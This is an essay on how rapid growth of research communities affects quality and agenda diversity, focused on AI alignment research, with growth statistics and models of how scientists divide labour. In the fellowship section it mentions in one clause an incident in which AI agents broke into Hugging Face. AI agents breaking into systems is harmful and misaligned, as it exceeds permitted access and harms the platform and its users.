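# How rapid growth of research communities affects the quality and diversity of their work

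## Why would anyone worry that a research field is growing too fast?

A research community, or field, consists of the people who work on a shared set of problems and who read, review and cite one another. When money arrives or a technique starts to work, a field whose members all knew each other can grow too large for that within a few years. Most people welcome this growth, since more researchers can try more ideas. Some researchers think it can also do harm, because newcomers may take up the time of the people best placed to make progress, the range of ideas may narrow, and work may drift toward whatever is easy to count. Sociologists and historians of science have studied parts of this question since the 1960s. It is now disputed in AI alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

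An exchange from 2022 covers most of the disagreement. Kat Woods had posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to use evidence and argument to do good, telling alignment researchers that it was too early to despair. Woods estimated that about 150 people worked full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, up from about five a decade earlier, and thought the problem probably needed tens of thousands for several decades. Woods argued that in the rest of science, except during the early Enlightenment, when there were few scientists and many easy discoveries, thousands of people have usually had to struggle with hard problems for every one who made a significant breakthrough. On this reasoning, slow progress from 150 people is to be expected and doesn't show that the problem is hopeless.

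A commenter under the post rejected the premise that more people means more progress, arguing that a company with a hard technical problem assigns its best people and supports them well rather than assigning 10,000 employees. The commenter said that top alignment researchers often complained in interviews that people with little context were crowding their social circles and making the community a worse place to think, and that many of those with the best chance of a breakthrough were busy dealing with newcomers. The commenter also said that promising new lines of research had become much rarer over the previous five years, while the effective altruism movement around the field grew. The commenter predicted that 10,000 people working from the confused understanding of the problem that existed in 2022 would end up chasing metrics that had little to do with progress, and thought cognitive psychologists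 had done the same with p-values, the statistic used to decide whether a result counts as significant.

The second claim rested on a theory that large groups need conformity in order to coordinate. The theory also held that one member can damage the group's reputation more easily than one member can create something valuable, so as the group grows, more people have a reason to stop others' risky experiments. The commenter's main example was Covid-19. More countries and more researchers could have tried something unusual in 2020 than in any earlier pandemic, yet health authorities converged on much the same policies. This example supports the worry about research fields less than it seems to, because the convergence was among regulators rather than researchers, and the commenter granted that scientific innovation was probably greater than in earlier pandemics.

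Woods conceded that nobody yet knew how to absorb 10,000 people usefully, and that proxy measures would be a real danger. But Woods argued that more people means more attempts, which is why cities produce more innovation than small towns. Alignment had surprisingly few lines of research, so each new one would raise the odds that somebody was on the right track. The 10,000 people could also work in hundreds of separate organisations, with each person dealing with about as many colleagues as before. Woods allowed that large companies may well innovate less than small ones, but said that this concerns coordination inside a firm. To apply it to a whole field, the commenter would have to show that more start-ups lead to less innovation, which seems hard to do. Woods also thought it would be odd if 150 happened to be the ideal number.

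Woods suspected that observers saw few new ideas because they had grown pessimistic. Someone who believes alignment is close to impossible will find every new proposal unpromising, however good it is. Woods also suggested that newcomers may have learned to defer to established researchers, or may have found existing programmes to join, whereas the founders had to invent their own.

The commenter replied that start-up founders can work independently because they can judge their success, roughly and in the long run, by the money they make, whereas alignment researchers have no such measure. Most newcomers to alignment need structure and mentoring, so they gather round the same few people and have to coordinate. If that is right, Woods's hundreds of separate organisations would be separate mainly in name. Whether newcomers cluster may matter more than how many arrive, because the theory about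 crowds mostly doesn't apply if they spread out. Woods had headcounts, but neither side had figures on where newcomers went. The interviews are testimony from an unspecified group of researchers, and the commenter acknowledged that not all of them reported the problem.

Both positions still have supporters. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from the end of 2024, argues that most AI safety researchers now work on problems because they are easy, like someone who searches for lost keys under the streetlight. *How hard a problem is alignment?* takes Woods's side. It compares the person-years that alignment may need with those spent on the steam engine and the Apollo programme, guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. The field has kept growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety went from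 about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, though its starting figure is twice Woods's.

### What the disputed words mean

A research agenda is a line of work with its own account of the problem and its own plan for making progress on it. Agendas are hard to count, even with this definition. When another participant in the 2022 discussion said that alignment was enjoying an explosion of new groups and agendas, the commenter agreed about the groups but said that nearly all the agendas were at least five years old. For example, the commenter classed work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows, as part of scalable oversight, the older effort to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. The two have different plans but may share an account of the problem, so whether they count as one agenda or two depends on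 which criterion is used. Anyone testing the claim that new agendas have become rare has to choose a criterion first.

Agenda diversity covers both how many distinct agendas a field pursues and how evenly its effort is spread over them. A convenient summary is the effective number of agendas, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of effort:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Suppose a field has 100 people, with 25 on each of four agendas. Each share is 0.25, the squares add up to 0.25, and the effective number of agendas is 4. Now 300 newcomers arrive, of whom 240 join the first agenda and 20 join each of the others. The groups then have 265, 45, 45 and 45 members, and the effective number falls to about 2.1, even though every agenda has gained people. Woods could point out that the three smaller groups have nearly doubled, and the commenter could point out that most of the field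 now works on one agenda. Both would be right.

A canon is the small set of works that most papers in a field cite. It gives newcomers a common vocabulary and saves researchers from repeatedly arguing about first principles. It also directs their attention, so a good idea outside the canon may go unread for a long time.

Quality is hard to define. Good work should at least be correct and bring the field closer to solving its problem, but people disagree about what counts as closer. *What is 'Good Science'?*, a University of Waterloo research brief, distinguishes "field-aligned" science, which produces new data and advances established agendas, from "field-disruptive" science, which questions assumptions and methods. The scientists in the study valued both, but found that institutions and colleagues tended to reward only field-aligned work. A growing field could therefore get better at field-aligned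 work while neglecting the field-disruptive kind.

Researchers who study whole fields cannot read every paper, so they commonly use citations as a stand-in for quality. People do tend to cite what they find useful, but citation counts also depend on how fast the literature grows. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), the historian of science Derek J. de Solla Price estimated that the average paper drew one new citation a year and that a new paper needed about 12 references, so the literature grew by a twelfth, or about 8 per cent, each year. If a field's literature instead doubles in a year, and its new papers also carry 12 references each, all to the field's earlier papers, the average earlier paper collects 12 citations that year instead of one, with no change in its quality. Timing also distorts the count, because researchers in a hurry look mostly at early impact.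 According to Fin24's *Where do disruptive ideas happen?* (2019), papers that open new branches of research gather citations for longer, even when their early impact is lower.

A proxy metric is something measurable that people use in place of the progress they want, such as a citation count or a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI systems. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal once people work toward the measure. Suppose a department wants thorough experiments and notices that its most thorough groups also publish the most papers, so it starts to promote people by paper count. A group with twelve experiments that belong together now splits them into four papers instead of publishing one. Its count quadruples, but the department has learned nothing extra, and paper counts no longer show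 who is thorough. This can happen in a field that isn't growing, but the suspicion is that people in growing fields will rely more on such counts once they can no longer read each other's work.

### Size, growth rate and age

People who say that a field has become "too big" may mean its size (the number of people or papers per year), its growth rate (the yearly percentage change in that number) or its age (the number of years since it began). Fields of the same size can grow at very different rates. Suppose two fields have 800 members each, one staying the same size and the other doubling every year, and each loses 10 per cent of its members annually, the exit rate Price gave for authors and journals.

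| | Static field | Doubling field |
|---|---|---|
| Members now | 800 | 800 |
| Members a year ago | 800 | 400 |
| Joined within the past year | 80 (10%) | 440 (55%) |
| In the field for two years or more | 648 (81%) | 162 (20%) |

If it takes two years to become a useful mentor, the static field has about four mentors for each junior member, while the doubling field has about one mentor for every four juniors. Since both fields have 800 people, any trouble caused by the shortage of mentors comes from the growth rate. That trouble would ease within a few years if growth stopped, even if all 800 people stayed, but there would still be 800 people's papers to read.

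The two fields may also differ in age. If the doubling field has always grown at the same pace, it had about three members eight years ago, while the static field could be eight years old or eighty. A young field may have plenty of unclaimed ideas and no canon, and an old one the reverse, so simply comparing a fast-growing field with a stable one will often mix the effects of growth with those of youth.

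The claims made about alignment research in 2022 concern its growth rate, its size and its age. Complaints about newcomers with little context are about growth rate, while the theory that large groups enforce conformity is about size. The supposed drop in new agendas could come from either of these, or from age alone. Woods's remark about founders amounts to the age explanation, that people invent agendas when there are none to join. In those years the field was growing quickly while also becoming larger and older, so nobody could tell these explanations apart from inside the field.

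### Price and the growth of science

In lectures published in 1963 as *Little Science, Big Science*, Price asked what growth does to science as a whole. In their foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert K. Merton and Eugene Garfield credit the book with doing much to found scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. The book's central finding was that science had doubled in size every 10 to 15 years since the time of Newton. If the doubling time is 15 years, the number of scientists doubles three times during a 45-year working life. This leads to the book's famous result that about seven in eight of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive at any given moment, whether in 1700 or in 1963.

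Science has normally grown by around 7 per cent a year and has kept making discoveries for three centuries, so the worry has to be about much faster growth, not growth as such. Price broke the 7 per cent down into about 17 per cent entering and 10 per cent leaving each year, which makes roughly one member in six a newcomer. Woods's figures for AI safety, from five people to 150 in ten years, imply growth of about 40 per cent a year. With the same exit rate, more than one member in three would be new.

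Price worried about the limits to growth. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes his warning that another hundredfold expansion would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". By 1965 Price believed that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and parts of Europe had been falling behind its earlier rate since about 1950, though he expected developing countries to keep up the world rate. Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, dated the end of the expansion to around 1970, while Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, find the literature still doubling every 12 years. Both can be right if the growth moved to other countries, much as Price expected.

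Price's ideas about who does the important work bear more directly on the dispute. He held that about half of a field's papers come from roughly the square root of its number of authors, and that this core produces an even larger share of the important work. By that rule, when a field grows 67-fold, from 150 people to 10,000, its core grows only eightfold, from about 12 to 100, and everyone else makes demands on the core's attention. If this were true, it would be a strong argument for the commenter's side.

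The rule does not hold up well. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, an essay on whether a few scientists drive progress, cites a count of 15 million people who published between 1996 and 2011. The rule would put the core at the square root of that number, or about 3,900 people. But the 150,000 people who published in every one of those years, who must include nearly all of the most prolific, wrote only 40 per cent of the papers. They did write 87 per cent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations, so Price was right that important work is concentrated, though wrong about how quickly the core shrinks as a share of all researchers.

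In *Little science, big science revisited* (1985), Stephen Cole and G. S. Meyer tested whether growth dilutes talent. They counted the new assistant professors whom American physics departments with doctoral programmes appointed each year from 1963 to 1975. Hiring rose sharply and then fell sharply over this period. If growth dilutes talent, the large intakes should have contained a smaller proportion of productive people. Instead, the share whose work received at least one citation within three years of appointment stayed roughly constant. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of capable contributors rises in line with the number of entrants. One citation in three years is a low threshold, so the result could miss a decline at the very top. Still, it counts against the idea that a field must lower its standards to grow. It does not show whether the newcomers made life harder for the people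 already there.

Price also noticed that citations tied papers into clusters, with strong links inside each cluster and much weaker ones between them. A typical cluster had about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. He called these groups "invisible colleges", circles small enough for their members to deal with each other personally. Alignment in 2022, at about 150 people, was roughly the size of one college, so growth from there meant that researchers could no longer all know each other. A field of 10,000 would contain roughly a hundred colleges. The weak links between clusters give some support to Woods's picture of many small worlds, each with its own habits. But they can't show whether the groups think independently, because groups that seldom cite each other may still depend on the same funders and follow the same fashions.

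## How fast has alignment research grown?

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of people working on technical AI safety roughly doubled, while the number of AI safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences grew about fifteenfold. Both figures cover AI safety as a whole, because neither count cleanly separates alignment from the rest. The number of papers grew much faster mainly because most of the new ones come from people who don't work at safety organisations.

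### Counting people

The staff figures come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and intuitively guessed how many full-time equivalents each had. In September 2025 the technical list contained 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents. McAleese estimates that there were about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022.

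If a quantity grows from N₁ to N₂ in t years, its doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂ / N₁)

For technical staff this gives three years, or growth of about 26 per cent a year.

The guesses for single organisations can be quite inaccurate. McAleese gives Google DeepMind 30 people and the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10, whereas commenters put them at more than 40 and about 18. Such errors would not affect the growth rate if they were equally large in both years, but the 2022 and 2025 estimates come from different lists. The organisations on the newer list that already existed in 2022 account for 386 people at the sizes McAleese gives them, not 300. A starting figure of 386 would give a doubling time of about four and a half years. That is probably too long, because it assumes that Anthropic, founded in 2021, already had all 40 of its safety researchers in 2022.

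Other calculations give doubling times closer to three years. McAleese's curve for 2010 to 2025, which also holds each organisation at its present size, rises by 21 per cent a year, doubling every 3.6 years. An earlier version, in which each organisation grew steadily from its founding, gave 28 per cent a year and a doubling time of 2.8 years. A much lower pair of estimates, about 30 people in 2017 and 100 in 2022, implies 2.9 years. Estimates of the number of researchers in 2022 therefore differ by a factor of three, but the growth rates are roughly similar.

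The true number in 2025 may be well above 600. One commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all risen since the earlier version, and inferred that McAleese keeps discovering people who were already in the field. If that pattern continues, the commenter suggested, the true 2025 figure is 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that some of the revision came from the change of model. Other commenters pointed out that the list omits many Chinese groups and people who do safety research outside safety organisations.

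About 240 of the 604 work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The largest of these organisations are the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This fits Woods's view that the field grows by adding organisations.

Non-technical work, such as policy research and advocacy, went from about 100 to 500 full-time equivalents over the same three years. That would be a doubling time of 15 months, but I would not rely on that figure, because part of the rise comes from a change in who is counted.

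The 2022 figure covered researchers, whereas the 2025 list includes campaign groups and public bodies such as the European AI Office (50 people). The list also counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

Nobody seems to have published a full headcount for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate for AI companies alone of about 373 safety staff at four laboratories, or 3.4 per cent of their employees, with around 200 at OpenAI. McAleese had put OpenAI's figure at 15 only six months earlier. Hiring can hardly explain a thirteenfold difference, so the two must be counting different things. Olson's "safety-oriented roles" probably include people who deal with misuse or harm to users, while McAleese looked for teams working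 full time on technical AI safety.

### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than people, because conferences publish lists of what they accept. In July 2026 a small team released a public tracker of AI safety papers. The team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, the model sorted the papers into AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 of them (4.2 per cent) as AI safety.

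| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2025 the number of safety papers doubled about every eleven months, though growth was uneven. Between 2020 and 2023 the number doubled about every 18 months, and then it nearly quadrupled in a single year. In 2026 two of the three conferences accepted more safety papers than all three had in 2025.

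Some of this growth comes from the growth of machine learning as a whole. The three conferences accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so if safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 41 safety papers. The other 700 came from an increase in safety's share.

Some of the increase in safety's share of papers could come from relabelling existing kinds of work. The team admits that the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is unclear, and that some papers classed as safety are only loosely connected to serious risks. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so a paper on fooling image classifiers might count as safety research if it mentions safety there, and as ordinary machine learning if it doesn't. More authors had a reason to mention safety as the topic became popular, but nobody has measured how much this adds to the totals.

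The tracker also leaves out preprints, workshop papers, forum posts and the 70 to 80 per cent of submissions that the conferences reject. It lists 48 papers for 2022, but researchers produced more than 400 preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, that year. Some kinds of work rarely reach conferences. Control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, had only nine conference papers in eight years. Preprints and forum posts numbered fewer than 20 in 2017, so between then and 2022 they doubled at least every 14 months on average. Conference papers grew at about the same pace from 2019 to 2023, which makes it less likely that the rapid growth is specific to conferences.

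### Compared with the rest of science

Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The Memory of Science*, analysed 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012 and found that publications grew by about 4 per cent a year, doubling in nearly 18 years. The number of researchers grew faster, at 5 to 6 per cent a year.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications in all of science | 1965–2012 | 4% | 18 years |
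| Technical AI safety staff | 2022–2025 | 26% | 3 years |
| All papers at the three conferences | 2019–2025 | 29% | 2 years 9 months |
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 2019–2025 | 109% | 11 months |

Technical AI safety has therefore been adding people about five times as fast as science as a whole. If 10 per cent of members leave each year, the exit rate Price used, more than one in four people in the field at any time joined within the previous year, compared with about one in seven in science generally.

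But the growth in safety staff looks ordinary compared with growth in the rest of AI. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If so, safety researchers were becoming a smaller share of the AI workforce even while their field doubled.

### Why papers have outrun people

The team behind the tracker also searched the safety papers for authors affiliated with, or acknowledgements of, a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the team could retrieve. The number of papers with a link grew thirtyfold, while the number without one rose from four to 804. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the overall pattern.

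Most of the extra papers, then, come from people McAleese's list was unlikely to include. For example, a computer science professor who has always worked on language models might now have two students writing about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Their papers would be added to the tracker without increasing the headcount.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because even the number of papers with a link doubled about every 17 months, roughly twice as fast as the number of staff. Some of these papers come from university researchers with a grant. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder appears in only ten. Other papers come from trainees. MATS, a research fellowship, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation on the team's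 list, yet McAleese counts only 20 people there. Researchers at the large laboratories also co-author many papers that other groups lead. Google DeepMind led 42 papers but had authors on 107.

In the 2022 dispute, the complaint that newcomers were crowding the social circles of top researchers was about the dedicated organisations, where growth has been fast but not explosive. An academic who publishes one paper on jailbreaks may never meet any of those researchers, but the paper still adds to the work that somebody has to review and read. The amount of that work has grown much faster than the organisations' staff.

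### Ways into the field

Most new researchers who want to join a safety organisation start with a fellowship. MATS, which pairs fellows with established mentors, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in summer 2022. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It has since added an autumn cohort as part of a shift to three fellowships a year (MATS, 2026).

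Applications have risen faster than places. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 1,454 two cohorts earlier. About one applicant in 18 received an offer for summer 2026, compared with one in three in summer 2022. The same thing is happening in cooperative AI, a smaller part of the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications, up 35 per cent in a year, for 14 places.

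The largest programme is SPAR, which is part-time and remote and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Kairos, which runs it, received 6,000 applications for a later round that year, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people (Kairos, 2026). Kairos also supports university student groups, and the number of organisers in that programme has grown from 15 a semester to more than 100. Fellows generally join projects that mentors have already framed, so Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, treats project lists as a guide to which research directions the field considers promising.

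About 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish a technical fellowship in 2026, according to an estimate from that spring. That is three or four times the field's technical staff in 2025. Many of these fellowships are part-time, and some people take several in a row. But if even a third of the graduates found full-time research jobs, the staff would double in one year instead of three. It is unclear how many do. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, but it is unusually selective. Kairos, using a strict definition and what it calls a conservative method, could trace about 80 people from all its programmes into full-time roles at core safety organisations.

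Laboratories also bring people into the field through their own programmes. Anthropic says that between 25 and 50 per cent of the fellows in its earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. In late 2026 it also opened a paid residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety, with no background in machine learning required (Anthropic, 2026). Most other programmes bring in junior people who need mentors, while these residents could become mentors fairly soon.

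On 9 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced a resignation over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest over the following days, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Kairos had also seen interest climb, and many of its applicants mentioned Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It found that many of the additional applications were weaker and that strong ones had increased more slowly.

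The figures for staff and papers don't reflect any of this yet, and they leave out anyone who decided to change careers after reading Coxon's post. McAleese's count stops in September 2025, and the tracker's latest papers had all been through review by July 2026.

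## In theory, should more researchers mean more research agendas?

Woods expected more researchers to mean more attempts, while the commenter expected newcomers to gather around the same few people. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of how researchers choose what to work on, which help to show what each side has to assume. Some models support Woods's expectation and others support the commenter's. The results depend largely on what a researcher gains by leaving a popular approach and how much researchers copy one another.

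### Why credit can spread people out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who all want to find the structure of an important molecule. X-ray crystallography is more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models. But if every chemist uses crystallography, nobody tries the other method, and the community fails if crystallography doesn't work on this molecule. Kitcher then supposed that the chemists were selfish and wanted a prize for the discovery. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so a chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As more chemists use the better method, each one's chance of winning with it falls, so some switch to the other method.

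Suppose that approaches A and B have these chances of success when n people work on them:

A: 0.6(1 − e^(−0.1n))

B: 0.3(1 − e^(−0.1n))

With unlimited staff, method A would succeed 60 per cent of the time and method B 30 per cent, and each new person adds less to a method's chance of success than the one before. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances can be added.

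If a field has 10 people and all of them work on A, each expects 3.8 per cent of the credit. Someone who left to work on B alone would expect 2.9 per cent, so nobody leaves. As the field grows, each person's share on A shrinks, and once the field has 18 people, someone would expect more credit by moving to B. A field of 100 settles at 68 people on A and 32 on B, where everyone expects about 0.9 per cent and nobody gains by switching.

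Growth has raised the effective number of agendas from 1 to about 1.8. The field of 100 has an 89 per cent chance of success, compared with 60 per cent if everyone had stayed on A. A planner assigning people to approaches would put 53 on A and 47 on B, but that would raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

In this model, growth widens the range of approaches only while some remain untried. Beyond 100 people, B's share stays at about a third, because A is twice as promising. With only these two approaches, a field of 10,000 would be no more diverse than one of 100. But a third approach, with at most a 5 per cent chance of success, would attract its first researcher once the field reached about 190 people. By this reasoning, Woods's tens of thousands of researchers would take up many unlikely approaches that nobody in a field of 150 has a reason to try.

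Strevens (2003) uses similar reasoning in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* to explain why the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, however close the others were. Strevens treats this rule as a way of allocating resources among competing research programmes. It suits problems where making the same discovery twice is worth little. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the argument assumes published findings will replicate. If a first result may well be wrong, somebody should try to repeat it, but the rule discourages this.

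Kitcher's selfish chemists also need to know when somebody has succeeded, which the commenter says alignment researchers cannot tell. If colleagues give credit before anyone knows what works, researchers may get more of it in a crowded approach, where there are more people to read, cite and hire one another. Self-interest would then lead researchers to join approaches that are already crowded.

### When one person is too few

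In the worked example, the first person on B achieves more than anyone who joins later. Many approaches aren't like this, because they need shared tools, or enough people to check one another's work, before they produce much. Kitcher therefore also tried an S-shaped curve, on which progress starts slowly, speeds up once enough people have joined, and then levels off. If m people are enough to realise an approach's full chance of success, p, then a smaller number, n, have a chance of

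p × (3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³)

Suppose m is 20, the full chances are still 0.6 and 0.3, and all 100 people start on A. Each expects 0.6 per cent of the credit. Someone who switched to B alone would expect only about 0.2 per cent, so nobody switches, even though the field would do better with 20 or more people on each approach. Four people who switched together would expect nearly 0.8 per cent each, and others would then want to follow. Kitcher suggested a remedy of this kind, in which laboratory directors who switch take their graduate students with them.

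Kitcher concluded that a community that is too big can get stuck on one method. This would support the commenter, but it depends on the equations making m, the number of people B needs, a fixed fraction of the community. If B needs 20 per cent of the field, a lone researcher gains by switching from A to B in a field of 30 but not in a field of 40. If B always needs 20 people, growth makes switching more attractive, because each person's share on A shrinks while the reward for working on B alone stays the same. Somebody then switches once the field reaches about 280.

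So it matters whether the smallest workable agenda grows with the field. It might, if reviewers and funders come to expect experiments on a scale that only the largest groups can afford. Purely theoretical agendas would be less affected than those that need a lot of equipment.

### When everyone hears the same results

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how promising each approach is, but real researchers have to find this out. An approach that nobody works on produces no new evidence. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) showed that, for this reason, sharing results widely can be harmful.

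In Zollman's example, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two who think the new treatment is probably better test it. They are right, but each test has a 40 per cent chance of favouring the old one, so there is a 16 per cent chance that both do. If all four researchers then see both results, even the most optimistic one's estimate drops to 0.46, so nobody tests the treatment again and the mistake is permanent. If that researcher had seen only one of the bad results, the estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56 and the testing would have continued.

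Zollman then simulated larger groups choosing between a familiar method and a slightly better new one. Groups in which each member saw only two neighbours' results were slower to settle on a method, but more of them chose the better one. With ten researchers, the success rate was about 97 per cent when each saw two neighbours' results and 89 per cent when everyone saw all the results. Zollman also found that fully connected groups settle faster as they grow, which seems bad for a large field whose members all read the same forum.

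Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with different values and found that the harm occurs only when learning is hard. In Zollman's simulations, the new method worked 50.1 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. In groups of ten, raising the new method's rate to 51 per cent cut the advantage of isolation to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5 per cent the advantage vanished. Larger samples and larger groups also reduced the advantage. With 100 researchers, fully connected groups found the better method 99.1 per cent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds, while sparsely connected groups always found it but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

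Growth therefore makes this mistake less likely, because more people collect more evidence, but only if the extra people test the same two options and start with opinions of their own. Zollman's researchers begin with random opinions, so the chance that all of them initially prefer the old method is about one in a thousand for a group of ten and negligible for a group of 100. If those 100 took their opinions from three mentors, the chance would be one in eight. Clustering of the kind the commenter described could cancel much of the benefit of growth. Even a large field may also have only a handful of people testing each question if it splits into many small ones.

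In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman used stomach ulcers as a historical example. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The theory later proved correct. More recent historical work disputes that the study was so influential, and suggests that other examples of this kind of harm may be hard to find.

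The 2010 follow-up also showed that stubborn researchers can keep a neglected option under study without anyone withholding results. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer this remedy, along with higher standards of evidence, because it lets everyone use all the data. But if researchers are both stubborn and isolated, the group may never agree. Zollman (2025) reviews the later literature and finds no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

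Researchers in these simulations choose between two approaches and cannot invent new ones. The simulations can therefore show how long a minority agenda survives, but not whether more researchers would think of more agendas.

### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, gave their simulated researchers much more to explore, mapping a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, a particular combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The square's height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The map is flat apart from two hills. Researchers start on the flat ground and cannot see the whole map. "Followers" prefer squares that somebody has already tried, "mavericks" avoid them, and a control group ignores what other people have done.

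In the original simulations, 400 followers explored only 17 per cent of the valuable squares, while 100 mavericks explored 55 per cent. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the followers' share from 17 to 28 per cent, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a few mavericks stimulate everyone else. They also thought mavericks were at a professional disadvantage, because followers can borrow techniques and equipment while mavericks have to do more for themselves. If they were right, a field that grew by adding followers would waste most of its new members.

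Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the code and found two serious errors. On flat ground, the control researchers stood still 98 per cent of the time. Most followers stepped back and forth between the same two squares, because the code sent them to any explored square that was at least as high as their own, when it should have required a higher one. With the errors corrected, the researchers had explored these shares of the valuable squares after 200 steps:

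| | 10 researchers | 100 researchers | 200 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 7% | 23% | 29% |
| Mavericks | 8% | 37% | 51% |
| Controls, who ignore others | 19% | 67% | 84% |

The controls now do best, and mavericks no longer prompt followers to explore more. A group of 100 followers explored 23 per cent of the valuable squares alone and 21 per cent when 50 mavericks joined them, so any improvement in the total came from the mavericks' own work.

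Alexander and colleagues also doubted that results from a landscape with two smooth hills would generalise. They tried rugged landscapes, where the value of one choice depends on many others, and found that copying a colleague's improvement often brought no benefit. Other philosophers have tried to defend the original idea. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blamed implausible modelling choices and built a different landscape in which a mixture of followers and explorers does help. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that such mixtures help only when the problems are hard enough. Nobody knows what the landscape of a real field looks like, so these models cannot show how many mavericks a field needs.

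Their results on size are more consistent. Larger groups explore more, but with diminishing returns. In the corrected simulations, going from 100 to 200 researchers increased the area explored by 27 per cent for followers and 39 per cent for mavericks. However, a square counts as explored after a single visit, so the explored area could grow while most researchers were on the same hill. In that case, the field's effective number of agendas might fall.

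### Limited attention and shared reputations

In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), the sociologist Randall Collins traced networks of philosophers in Asia and Europe over more than two thousand years and argued that only about three to six schools of thought can flourish at once. Thinkers make their names by disagreeing with somebody, so there are nearly always at least two or three camps. But an audience can follow only a few arguments, so when there are more than about six camps, the weaker ones fail to recruit a next generation or merge with one another.

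If the ceiling applies to a whole field, growth from 150 people to 10,000 makes each camp larger without adding new ones. If it applies to each audience, growth can still add positions, provided the field splits. Price's figures imply about a hundred "invisible colleges" in a field of 10,000, and these could hold several hundred positions in total. Collins's evidence also comes from philosophy, which Collins contrasted with modern natural science, where researchers agree on results and move on to the next problem. The ceiling should matter most in fields where nobody can settle the argument, which is how the commenter described alignment.

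The commenter's own theory was about coordination and reputation. The claim that coordination needs conformity is most plausible when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers, because otherwise they can mostly publish without anyone's agreement. Conformity also isn't always harmful. *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (Zollman, 2010) found that it makes a group more reliable in some contexts.

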